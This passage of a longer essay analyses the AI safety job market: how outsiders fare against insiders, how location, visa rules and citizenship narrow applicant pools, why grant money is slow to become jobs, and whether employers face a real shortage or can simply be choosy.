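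There is very little evidence on how outsiders perform. In a discussion of *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”*, one commenter wanted Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, to hire more outside experts. To look for evidence, they listed all the major problems they knew the charity had faced and noted whether such experts had helped. To their dismay, outsiders had done worse than insiders about as often as they had done better. A second person who tried the same exercise also got mixed results, with striking examples on both sides.

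The commenter's list is more credible because it counts against their own earlier view, but they did not publish it. Another participant asked whether the experts had arrived only after something had gone wrong. If insiders had already set up the systems and made the main decisions, an outsider had to work within a plan designed for somebody else. A poor result in those circumstances is weak evidence of how the same person would have done if the organisation had hired them at the start.

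### How employers could find out

Employers could compare outsiders and insiders hired for the same kind of job by recording how soon each person could work without help, how well they were doing after a year, and whether they stayed. If outsiders caught up within weeks, as some employers expect, requiring context in advance would be hard to defend. If they were still struggling with strategic decisions after a year, the requirement would be justified for jobs that involve those decisions.

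Comparing the average performance of hired insiders and outsiders could mislead. Suppose an employer hires insiders who have at least a 60% chance of success but requires 80% from outsiders. The few outsiders it hires will probably do better than the insiders, even if outsiders in general are no better. That result would still suggest that the employer had rejected outsiders who were stronger than some of the insiders it hired.

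No small nonprofit could hire enough people to test this alone. If 20% of insiders and 30% of outsiders turned out to be bad hires, it would take nearly 300 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If the rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 in each group would be enough. Several organisations would have to pool their hiring records, including records of people who left.

An experiment on applications would give results sooner. An employer could remove referees, fellowships and community events from a random half of its applications before review, then give everyone who passed the same work test. If more outsiders in that half passed review and did just as well on the test, reviewers had been rejecting able people because of those details. The employer could also offer a random half of the outsiders a 30-hour reading course before the test, to see how much of any remaining gap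 it closes.

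## How far do location, visas and citizenship narrow the pool?

A strong candidate can miss out on a job because they can't move to its city or have no right to work there. AI safety jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, with a smaller group in Brussels for work on European policy. A few years ago, someone counted 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the 80,000 Hours board. Of these, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, 16 (14%) in London, and 35 (31%) elsewhere or remote. There seems to be no newer public count by city, and this one doesn't show how many jobs were remote.

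Some employers accept remote staff but prefer not to hire them. In an advertisement for a recruiting job on its own staff, 80,000 Hours (2026) prefers people in London, the Bay Area or Washington, and asks remote staff to overlap with British or American working hours for a few hours. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, was willing to consider summer fellows who couldn't relocate, but had only one fully remote fellow the year before.

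The same 80,000 Hours job pays $136,000 to $176,000 in San Francisco and $104,000 to $135,000 for remote work elsewhere in the US. The San Francisco salary is about 30% higher, so an organisation paying on this scale could employ 13 remote staff for the price of ten in San Francisco, and would need less office space.

### Why employers want people in one place

MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person, because much of what they gain comes from daily contact with each other and others in the field. Mentors usually meet each fellow for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Fellows could hold those meetings by video call, but they would miss talking over lunch with researchers from other groups.

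*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar benefit from a six-month fellowship, which brought its author to the Bay Area and provided a mentor, contacts and time to learn. The author could not imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the AI safety community without something similar. Living near employers also helps newcomers become known to people who might later recommend them.

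Being in the same office may also make supervision easier. A junior researcher can ask a colleague at the next desk a two-minute question instead of losing an afternoon to a mistake. If senior staff have little time, this could be a good reason to refuse remote juniors, though nobody seems to have measured the effect within the AI safety field.

In policy, it matters most to be near officials. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people working on American policy will probably have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and those working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels.

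Employers can pay some of the costs of moving. MATS (2026) covers housing, meals and travel for its autumn fellows, and the *Careers* page of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, lists relocation support as a benefit. Money is less help to someone whose partner can't change jobs or whose children are at school. Experienced professionals, whom employers find hardest to recruit, are more likely to be in this position than recent graduates.

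### American work visas in late 2026

The H-1B is the main American work visa for graduates in skilled jobs. The employer applies for it, and it lasts three years with a possible three-year extension, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities. When employers ask for more than that, the government holds a lottery in March, and the winners can start work in October. An AI company that finds the right person in April 2026 has to wait for the March 2027 lottery. If the person wins, they can start in October 2027, 18 months after the company chose them.

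Universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research bodies don't have to enter the lottery and can apply at any time. The law firm Duane Morris (2025) says that staff of other employers can also avoid it if they spend at least half their working time on duties for one of these organisations. This gives research nonprofits an advantage over AI companies in hiring foreigners. But a nonprofit that mainly lobbies or runs training programmes may not count as a research organisation.

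In September 2025, President Trump announced that new H-1B applications would require a $100,000 payment. This covered people outside the US, but not those already in the country who were changing from another visa, such as a student visa. A judge in Washington upheld the payment in December 2025, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen, but a judge in Massachusetts struck down the rules for collecting it in June 2026. In July, an appeals court refused to suspend the Massachusetts ruling, finding that the government was unlikely to win its appeal.

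On 18 September 2026, Trump extended the payment requirement for another year. Washington University in St Louis tells the foreign staff it sponsors that the requirement remains blocked but could return.

The government has also proposed a $103,265 fee that would not depend on the proclamation. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, would charge it for every application subject to the annual limit. There seems to be no final rule yet. The table shows how each measure would affect a person's first H-1B.

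| Employer and candidate | Lottery | $100,000 payment (blocked) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company, candidate abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI company, candidate studying in the US | Yes | No | Yes |
| Research nonprofit, candidate abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Research nonprofit, candidate studying in the US | No | No | No |

WashU expected to owe the $100,000 fee for its hires from abroad, even though universities are exempt from the lottery, so research nonprofits would probably owe it too. If both measures took effect, an AI company would have to pay $203,265 to hire one person from abroad.

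A fixed visa fee is a bigger deterrent to hiring juniors than seniors. Spread over the visa's first three years, the $100,000 fee adds about $33,000 a year, which is 22% of a $150,000 salary but 8% of a $400,000 one. The legal blog Employment Law Worldview expected that planned changes to the visa lottery and minimum pay would also hurt entry-level applicants most. So visa policy gives AI companies another reason to prefer experienced people.

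The O-1 visa, for people with "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit and no lottery. Applicants have to provide evidence of their achievements, such as prizes, influential publications or invitations to judge other people's work. A senior researcher may have this evidence, but most people who have just finished a fellowship don't.

### Britain

Britain has no lottery for work visas, but its Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from an employer with a government sponsorship licence, usually at a salary above a set minimum. A nonprofit with eight staff may never have applied for a licence, and would have to get one before it could hire a foreign candidate on this visa.

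The Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, but most applicants need an approved body to endorse them as leaders, or potential leaders, in their field. Like the O-1, it favours people with a track record, although the category for potential leaders opens it more to early-career researchers.

### Fellowships and trials for people abroad

MATS arranges J-1 visas (for educational and cultural exchange) for foreign fellows in Berkeley. It offers no visa support for its London office. MATS says that people who have trouble getting an American visa can probably take part from London, but this mainly helps those who already have the right to be in Britain. MATS sometimes lets strong candidates with other commitments participate part-time, though not on a J-1 visa. Remote places depend mainly on whether the mentor agrees, and according to its autumn 2026 announcement, MATS reserves them for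 exceptional candidates.

The J-1 covers the fellowship but not a later job with an American employer. A fellow from Brazil could spend three months in Berkeley, impress several employers, and then have to go home and wait for a work visa. Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B. MATS's extension of six to 12 months, which fellows can do remotely, gives them time to look for a job or apply for another visa. About 80% of the fellows who apply for the extension are accepted.

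In-person trials create a similar difficulty earlier in the hiring process. METR's process can include a trial of about two days at its office. METR reimburses travel and accommodation, and pays candidates for the trial if their visa allows it. A candidate in London who already has permission to enter the US has to take a long flight and a few days off work, but one who needs a visitor visa may also have to wait for a consulate appointment. The employer may choose another finalist in the meantime.

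Longer trials are even harder for people abroad. A foreign candidate could come to the US for two days of meetings, but a two-month paid trial there generally requires permission to work. Employers that rely on such trials will therefore learn less about foreign applicants than about local ones. A remote trial avoids this problem, but the employer learns less about how the person gets on with the team.

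### Government posts and people outside the US and Europe

Some government jobs are closed to foreigners, even those who already live in the country. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that government jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a specific qualification, such as a law degree. In the US, a clearance, which gives access to classified information, is generally open only to citizens.

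Citizenship rules can leave a post empty even when many capable people want it. Leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 said European citizens who knew about AI were among the hardest people to find. If an EU institution can appoint only EU citizens, more applications from Americans or Indians won't help it fill the post. The rule also reduces the already small supply of policy skills.

People outside the US and Europe have complained that the few openings for them are mostly technical. There seem to be no figures to test this, but it is plausible because technical work is easier to do from abroad than policy work. A researcher in Nairobi can run experiments on a rented computer in another country, but advising the US Congress usually means meeting its staff, and government posts often require citizenship. Time zones limit remote technical work too, since the working day in San Francisco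 falls during the night in Delhi.

Training is less tied to location than employment is. SPAR is entirely remote, so it can give someone in Lagos or Jakarta research experience, but it doesn't create a job there. If these graduates have no employers nearby and most distant ones won't hire remotely, they will apply to the same few remote posts or give up, so this part of the surplus comes directly from location.

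### One pool of applicants, filter by filter

Suppose two organisations in Berkeley each advertise a job and get 400 applications. One wants a junior researcher, and a fifth of its applicants would do the job well. The other wants a head of operations. As in the earlier charity example, 16 of its applicants are good enough managers, and each has a one-in-ten chance of also knowing AI safety well.

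All the numbers in the table are invented. In both pools, 100 people would not live in Berkeley. Another 120 would live there but could not get a work visa in time, and 20 more could not attend an in-person trial. The last row applies only to government posts that require citizenship. The filters remove the same proportion of good and bad candidates.

| People left after each filter | Applicants | Good junior researchers | Chance of at least one suitable head of operations |
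| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | 400 | 80 | 81% |
| Would live in Berkeley | 300 | 60 | 71% |
| Could also work there legally in time | 180 | 36 | 52% |
| Could also attend the trial | 160 | 32 | 48% |
| Are also citizens | 100 | 20 | 33% |

The junior post still has 32 good candidates after the three filters, so location can't explain why it would stay empty. If the employer hired remotely from any country, it would have 80 good candidates and might hire a better one, but it would still reject 399 people. The total of 400 applicants does overstate the competition, since only 160 of them could have taken the job.

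The same filters matter much more in the search for a head of operations. If ten organisations ran this search, about eight would find someone suitable without the filters and about five with them. The table may overstate the chance of success, because experienced managers are often less able to move. If only half as many of them got through the first three filters, the chance of finding someone suitable would drop from 48% to 28%.

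Location and visas therefore seem to explain little of the surplus of junior researchers in Berkeley or London, but they could explain a good part of the difficulty in filling senior and government posts. The little evidence available fits this. The applicant behind the 2019 forum post abandoned only one of 20 applications over a visa. Şahin and colleagues detected no effect of geographic mismatch, but they studied American workers, who don't need a visa to move between states.

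Employers could provide better evidence by counting, from their own records, how many finalists withdrew because they could not move, how many offers failed over a visa, and how often an office-based search ended without a hire even though a remote candidate was good enough. They could also advertise the same kind of operations post as remote in one round and office-based in the next. If the remote round produced several suitable people and the office-based round produced none, the requirement to move would be causing much of the shortage.

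## If there is money, why does it not become jobs?

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like METR to be many times larger and could raise the money, but that there were too few people to hire. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's August article. One of METR's researchers said the shortage limited the questions the team could study.

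METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advertisement for research staff, offers $285,548 to $503,000. An older advertisement, METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and METR would also pay a $21,000 referral bonus. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer.

### Does hiring senior people add anyone to the field?

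METR does recruit from those companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in September, arguing that competition makes every leading AI company invest too little in safety.

Senior people also leave funders. Carlsmith left the field's largest funder after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Ajeya Cotra, who also used to work there, is now at METR.

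A move like this doesn't add anyone to the field by itself, but it leaves a vacancy. Suppose METR hires a researcher from Anthropic, which replaces them with someone from a small nonprofit. The nonprofit promotes a junior and gives the junior's old job to someone who has just finished a fellowship, so the field grows by one person. If instead the nonprofit can't replace the person it lost, the field stays the same size, and the vacancy has moved to the employer with the least money to compete for staff.

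Some of these vacancies last for months. The head of the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds research, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By 1 November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor on its website, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders.

In an online discussion about where METR's earlier staff came from, Beth Barnes said that only two or three had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. She tracked this because she didn't want to take people away from other good work. A critic recognised about half the staff as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. The critic named 14 of them, including Barnes, and thought they would probably be working on related projects if METR didn't exist.

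Barnes conceded that she had overstated her first claim, but pointed out that many of the 14 had never held a full-time technical safety job. METR had hired one straight from an undergraduate degree and another partway through a doctorate. Another participant objected to counting only technical experience, saying that one more person with entrepreneurial or communication skills seemed much more valuable.

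The critic's list included some people who already had projects and others who were still looking for one. Hiring someone who was still looking adds to the field's workforce, even if they had attended its events for years. Barnes also listed 30 people at Anthropic who, as far as she could remember, had already spent years on safety at other companies, universities or nonprofits. Another participant agreed that Anthropic had taken far more experienced people from the rest of the field than METR had.

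### How a donation becomes a job

METR already has a director, a payroll and funders who know its work. A new organisation doesn't yet have these, so more has to happen before a donation to it creates jobs.

Suppose a donor offers $3 million in January to start a research group. A grantmaker busy with other proposals gets to it in April and takes until June to find someone to lead the group. The leader starts in September, sets up a legal entity and payroll, and advertises three research posts in November. The first researcher starts the following March, 14 months after the offer.

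An offer of $6 million would not have brought that date forward. A second grantmaker could have saved about three months, and a founder who was ready to start could have saved several more. At the end of this process, the group still needs a suitable candidate and someone with time to supervise them.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

The table uses Manifund's figures for 13 funders. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. A few totals include money for other causes. The staff numbers include operations, communications and other staff who support grantmaking.

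| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
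| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | 2 |
| Six smaller funders | $32 million | $93 million | 9 |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | 140 |

Hazell estimated, in 20 minutes and with little confidence, that 30 to 60 people investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raises the estimate to between 70 and 90. The smaller group directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and each member would have to direct $31 million to $62 million to distribute the 2026 total.

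Grantmaking teams have grown more slowly than the money. Hazell looked through old staff lists and found that Coefficient Giving had 2 to 2.5 times as many programme staff at the end of 2025 as three years earlier, which is growth of 26% to 36% a year. Its AI safety giving is set to more than double in 2026.

Hazell, who worked there until early 2026, regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough be turned down or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money may take years to reach projects for the same reason. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

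Coefficient Giving has had trouble hiring grantmakers. In May 2026 it extended an application deadline because too few people had applied, and it said it often ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. But by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have filled its posts or had no managers left to supervise more juniors.

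Hazell said juniors are riskier in grantmaking than in research. A manager can review a junior researcher's paper before anyone outside relies on it, but a junior grantmaker's opinion of a founder is much harder to check quickly, and millions of dollars may depend on it. Hazell also thought that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

The field needs more grantmakers if they investigate each grant more thoroughly. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving was short-staffed because its grantmakers spend so long forming their own detailed view of each grant, and asked why it didn't lower that standard. Hazell replied in June 2026 that funders already seemed to be investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

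Other funders rely on part-time help. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 part-time advisers to recommend $63 million in grants in its main 2026 round. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share the work of assessing projects, has decided its first round. Manifund lists 15 part-time evaluators for that round. Part-time help lets funders give out a lot of money with few full-time staff, but the advisers and evaluators mostly choose among projects that have already applied.

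### Why founders limit the number of jobs

There may not be enough good projects to fund. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its technical safety funding too much. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

Coefficient Giving has therefore begun to design organisations and look for people to run them. It wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. According to Manifund, it launched a call for founders in September 2026, with funding that ranges from $200,000 for an early idea to more than $200 million for a large expansion. If it found 20 founders and each hired ten people, the field would gain 200 jobs, close to a fifth of its estimated size in 2025.

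Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, acknowledges that founders are scarce but says grantmakers can find more by searching longer. Much of the success so far has come from people outside the team's own network. A commenter with some experience of starting organisations this way was less optimistic, writing that it is hard to convey a vision to someone else and that the people talented enough to carry it out are usually already doing something just as good.

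Hiring ten more grantmakers could also take away a few potential founders, because some people could do either job. Hazell thinks that founding ambitious organisations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking, and that the choice may be close for someone who could do either at a senior level. Another commenter argued that if there is plenty of money and too little to spend it on, some grantmakers should leave to work on projects themselves.

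A new organisation also needs someone to handle contracts, pay and recruitment. Experienced operations staff are hard to find, so a founder with a large grant may spend the first months doing this work instead of hiring researchers.

### How much of the new money can pay salaries?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At that valuation, the company's pledge alone is worth $75 billion, about 40 times what the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

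Nobody seems to have published how much of this will go to AI safety, and a commenter on the effective altruism forum pointed out that the founders' pledges are not legally binding. Forecasts of future giving cover many causes, not only AI safety. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

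Donors can take a long time to pay what they have promised. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants to help society withstand risks from AI, but by November it had not published a list of them. Manifund could find only three named staff working in that area.

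A public recommendation doesn't guarantee funding either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew one in October, three days after announcing its results, because it objected to the recipient's public statements. It had already paid the recipient a smaller, earlier grant.

Suppose each employee of a nonprofit costs $300,000 a year, including pay and overheads. The nonprofit has a two-year grant of $3 million, and a donor intends to give it shares worth another $3 million. The grant will cover five people for two years. If the director hires ten people instead, the money will run out after one year. The donor's shares would then cover the second year, but if they had lost 80% of their value, they would cover only about ten weeks.

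In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft said that the AI model Claude had estimated 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher. Chen also suspects that two of the field's biggest donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI. A crash could therefore reduce several donors' giving in the same year, so even an organisation with four funders may be less secure than it looks.

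A director who hires only as many people as the signed grants can support is therefore sensible, even when newspapers report billions in pledges. This caution limits hiring less when grants are longer. BlueDot, the nonprofit that runs introductory courses, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. Its chief executive says it grew from 6 to 20 people in six months of 2026 and plans to reach about 50 within another year. BlueDot is only one organisation, though, and it had other donors too.

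### Who is still short of money?

When Beth Barnes said that money isn't the limit, she was talking about METR, a well-known organisation with an established record. People with small or new projects have a harder time getting funding. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and argued that the field lacked the capacity to distribute money well, particularly to smaller projects.

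The round funded 33 of its 581 applications, or 5.7%, which is also the share of applicants MATS offered places to in summer 2026. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round because the money ran out.

Small grants have become easier to get from BlueDot, which decides on its smallest ones in about five days. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, nearly all of them that year. But the average grant is only about $7,200, which might pay for a short project or a trip but not for a job. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, which used to pay newcomers to try research for several months, closed in August 2026. It had given away $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but its public records show only $1.2 million for 2025.

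Larger organisations can also lack money if their work doesn't suit the main funder, Coefficient Giving, which accounts for 54% of expected 2026 giving in the table. Hazell notes that grantmakers sometimes can't fund work they think is good because their donors don't want to support it. Muehlhauser says some organisations with unfilled budgets are looking for money from elsewhere, which is scarcer.

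Some of the alternatives to Coefficient Giving draw on the same donor. Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and joined the first round of Lightcone Commons. The forum version of Manifund's list, *AI safety funder bulletin*, notes that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. Public interest in AI had not yet brought in many large new donors.

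Some employers can't accept the new wealth. METR takes no money from leading AI companies or their employees, so that it can judge their models independently, although it accepts free computing power. An Anthropic engineer who became rich from the listing could not donate to METR while still working at Anthropic. If AI company employees provide most of the field's money, the organisations that check those companies will be able to accept a smaller share of it.

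### Could higher pay bring in more people?

METR can't find enough people at the pay it now offers. Higher pay might attract more, but it could be very expensive. Suppose a nonprofit pays each of its 35 staff $400,000 and could attract five more people at $500,000. If it had to give its existing staff the same pay, the five new salaries would cost $2.5 million a year and the raises another $3.5 million, so each extra person would cost $1.2 million a year. A director might decide against this and truthfully tell a reporter that the nonprofit can't find people, even though it could hire some with a large enough donation.

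Most nonprofits in the field have more room to raise pay than METR. The 80,000 Hours recruiting job mentioned earlier pays at most $176,000 in San Francisco, about a third of METR's top salary, though for different work. An employer that offers this much and can't fill a senior post hasn't tested whether doubling the salary would attract someone from another industry.

The effect of higher pay also depends on who takes the job. If METR raises its pay and attracts a researcher from another safety nonprofit, that nonprofit then has a vacancy to fill. The field gains if the raise instead attracts a security engineer from a bank or a scientist from a university laboratory. By Beth Barnes's count, most of METR's staff had never worked full-time in technical AI safety before, so hiring from outside the field seems possible there. Employers that insist on candidates with years of context would gain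 less from paying more.

Anthropic's listing may make it easier or harder for METR to recruit. Anthropic employees who can sell enough shares to feel financially secure may be more willing to take a salary without shares. But someone choosing between the two employers can now look up what Anthropic's shares are worth, and may find METR's offer less attractive. The listing is too recent for either effect to show up in hiring figures, and Benton left Anthropic almost three months before it.

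METR can't match the shares that AI company employees hold, but its president, Chris Painter, thinks more of them might join if governments set clear rules for AI or the industry agreed on common standards. A bill under discussion when Business Insider visited would require developers of large models to have outside organisations audit their security, and METR could become one of the auditors. Painter believes the field could grow very quickly with clear rules.

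## Is there a real shortage, or can employers simply afford to be choosy?

Some people think the shortage is mostly an illusion. In the February 2026 forum debate about 80,000 Hours, Nick, who signed later comments as Nicolae, described an employer with 300 good applicants. It will pass over someone who could be great after a couple of months of training and choose someone who can do the job sooner with less supervision. Nick didn't blame employers, since anyone with so many candidates would do the same. But applicants who have heard that the field needs more people then find that employers already have plenty of good candidates.

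Nick added that many of these organisations have money but, unlike technology companies during the pandemic, create few jobs. He compared them to a business that already has enough staff.

A few years ago, someone who had run several hiring rounds at an AI safety research group wrote that there were far more good applicants than posts. AI safety employers could choose people who would contribute almost immediately, while employers in other industries expected to spend a couple of months training new staff.

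Barnes answered that many applicants don't fit the jobs and that organisations lack managers. Nick replied that funders should then pay for more management capacity. Another commenter asked whether people in the field should create more jobs before asking for more people.

Nick's proposal to pay for management capacity would also test Nick's theory, because it mostly means hiring managers, who employers say are among the hardest people to find. If employers are merely choosy, they could fill the new posts quickly from their existing applicants, but if suitable experienced managers are scarce, the money would mainly create more vacancies.

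An employer with 300 good applicants for one post can be choosy and still hire one of them, so choosiness explains the 299 rejections but not why a post stays empty for months.

### Three tests for a shortage

Economists usually judge whether there is a shortage by what employers do. If employers can't find enough suitable people at current pay, they should raise pay, take longer to fill posts, and accept people they would once have rejected. If good candidates are plentiful, pay should stay flat or fall, posts should fill quickly, and requirements should rise.

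Pay has gone up for some technical jobs. For example, METR's latest job advertisement offers more than an older one. But METR competes with AI companies for the same people. In 2026 The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reported that many candidates were getting their lowest offers in years while AI engineers did extremely well. Rising pay at METR may therefore reflect a general shortage of AI engineers. There seems to be no public record of how pay has changed for operations, policy or grantmaking jobs in AI safety.

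Flat pay wouldn't rule out a shortage, either. As 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018, an organisation that offers more to attract one person often has to raise everyone's pay, so it may prefer to keep looking.

How long vacancies stay open is harder to check, because nobody seems to publish this for AI safety. The closest figures come from animal advocacy. In a discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a staff member at a careers organisation in that field said the organisation had published 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had re-advertised 18% of about 380 "high-impact" jobs, compared with 2.5% of the rest. This suggests that some jobs are much harder to fill, but the organisation had used known skill shortages to help decide which jobs counted as high-impact, so the comparison is partly circular. Employers may also have turned down good applicants before re-advertising.

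Even a full record of advertisements would miss most senior hiring if Barnes is right that over 80% of it happens without a public posting. The senior posts that are advertised may be the ones employers couldn't fill through their contacts, which would make senior people look scarcer than they are. Slow hiring can also be mistaken for a shortage of candidates, as when a post takes eight months to fill because the employer has eight stages of selection.

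Hiring requirements are the best evidence of whether a shortage is real, and they differ by role. The shortage is clearest in grantmaking. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, funders often hire grantmakers with little professional experience, even though career advisers describe grantmaking as a job for people who already know a field well. Organisations have also promoted juniors into senior operations posts. In junior research, by contrast, employers want people who need less supervision than before, and some fellowships leave places empty rather than lower their standards.

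Employers may hire people with more experience than they advertised for. Barnes counted 287 biosecurity jobs listed on the 80,000 Hours board in 2025, of which 113 (39%) were labelled entry-level or junior. A commenter replied that it was important to check who got these jobs, because in a competitive round they might go to people with far more experience than the label suggests. Neither Barnes nor the commenter had information on who was hired.

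There appears to be a surplus of junior researchers and a shortage of grantmakers. Pay for senior technical staff also suggests a shortage, though partly because AI companies want to hire them too. For senior operations staff, employers have relaxed their requirements for experience but often not for context, so whether there is a real shortage depends partly on whether the jobs require that much context.

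### What did employers say a hire was worth?

Employers' own valuations seem to show a severe shortage. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (80,000 Hours, 2018) surveyed 37 people, mostly leaders of effective altruism organisations, who answered at least some of the questions. Respondents included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and several AI safety nonprofits. The survey asked how much money they would need today to make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for them or anyone else, for three years.

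In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, put a different version of the question to 25 people at a meeting for leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement. They compared the value of hiring their first choice for a typical post with the value of hiring their second choice, and with leaving the post empty.

| What the employer would lose | Junior | Senior |
| --- | --- | --- |
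| A recent hire for three years, 2017 median | $250,000 | $1 million |
| A recent hire for three years, 2018 median | $450,000 | $3 million |
| Any hire at all, 2024 average | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| The first choice but not the second, 2024 average | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| The first choice but not the second, 2024 median | $50,000 | $225,000 |

The 2018 figures are far above normal salaries, but as 80,000 Hours explained in a forum post that year, they were for existing staff, and a new hire might not work out. Suppose a junior who works out is worth $450,000 to an employer, but a new hire has only a 60% chance of working out and otherwise costs the team $150,000. Finding and training the person takes $100,000 of senior staff time. The employer can then expect to gain $270,000 − $60,000 − $100,000, or $110,000. A manager could easily have a better use for that senior staff time.

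The same post suggested that some organisations grow at a fixed rate and so have only a few places for new staff each year. Getting a better person into one of those places is very valuable, but the organisation still turns away everyone else. The post also pointed out that the survey measured the value of hires in donations. If an organisation has no good use for more money, its leader may say they would give up millions to keep someone, even if the person's work isn't worth that much.

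80,000 Hours itself came to distrust the figures. Respondents had answered quickly, and those who had seen the previous year's results may have been influenced by them. In 2019 it added that the exact numbers weren't a reliable guide for job seekers, funders or employers.

The 2024 questions are more useful because they account for the employer's option to hire someone else. On average, respondents put the gap between their first and second choices at about a third of the value of filling the post. One commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* found this hard to believe, because it would mean that the first choice working two-thirds of the time was as good as the second choice working full-time. The commenter also doubted that an employer would pick the same person if it repeated the hiring process with different test questions.

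If a selection score correlates at 0.5 with job performance, the top scorer among 100 applicants would on average be only 0.18 standard deviations better at the job than the runner-up, and there would be about a 44% chance that the runner-up was better. So employers are probably overconfident about their first choices. But if leaders subtracted pay from the value of a hire, a small difference in output could still be a large share of what remained. Someone who produces $300,000 of value and costs $210,000 is worth $90,000 to the employer. A runner-up who produces 10% less for the same pay is worth $60,000, a third less.

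Rethink Priorities put the median value of a second-choice junior hire at $95,000 and noted that this may be close to what it costs an organisation to hire someone. If so, an employer could reasonably reject a good candidate and leave the post empty.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours corrected several other misunderstandings in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. It warned that an organisation can value its recent hires highly without hiring being its top priority. It also said that "talent gaps" included those outside effective altruism nonprofits, since government, universities and companies could take far more people. It advised readers to apply for jobs that might suit them, but to keep a good backup plan and probably not quit their current job.

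### What does a bigger pool of applicants buy?

An employer that can be choosy still has to decide how many applicants it wants. A participant in the February debate argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would be almost as good, and the community would spend 90% less time on applications.

If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. With ten times as many applicants, the best candidate is about 0.7 standard deviations better. But an employer can't see ability directly, and if its selection score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, these gains halve.

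| Applicants | Ability of the best person | Ability of the top scorer (validity 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations above average | 0.8 above |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

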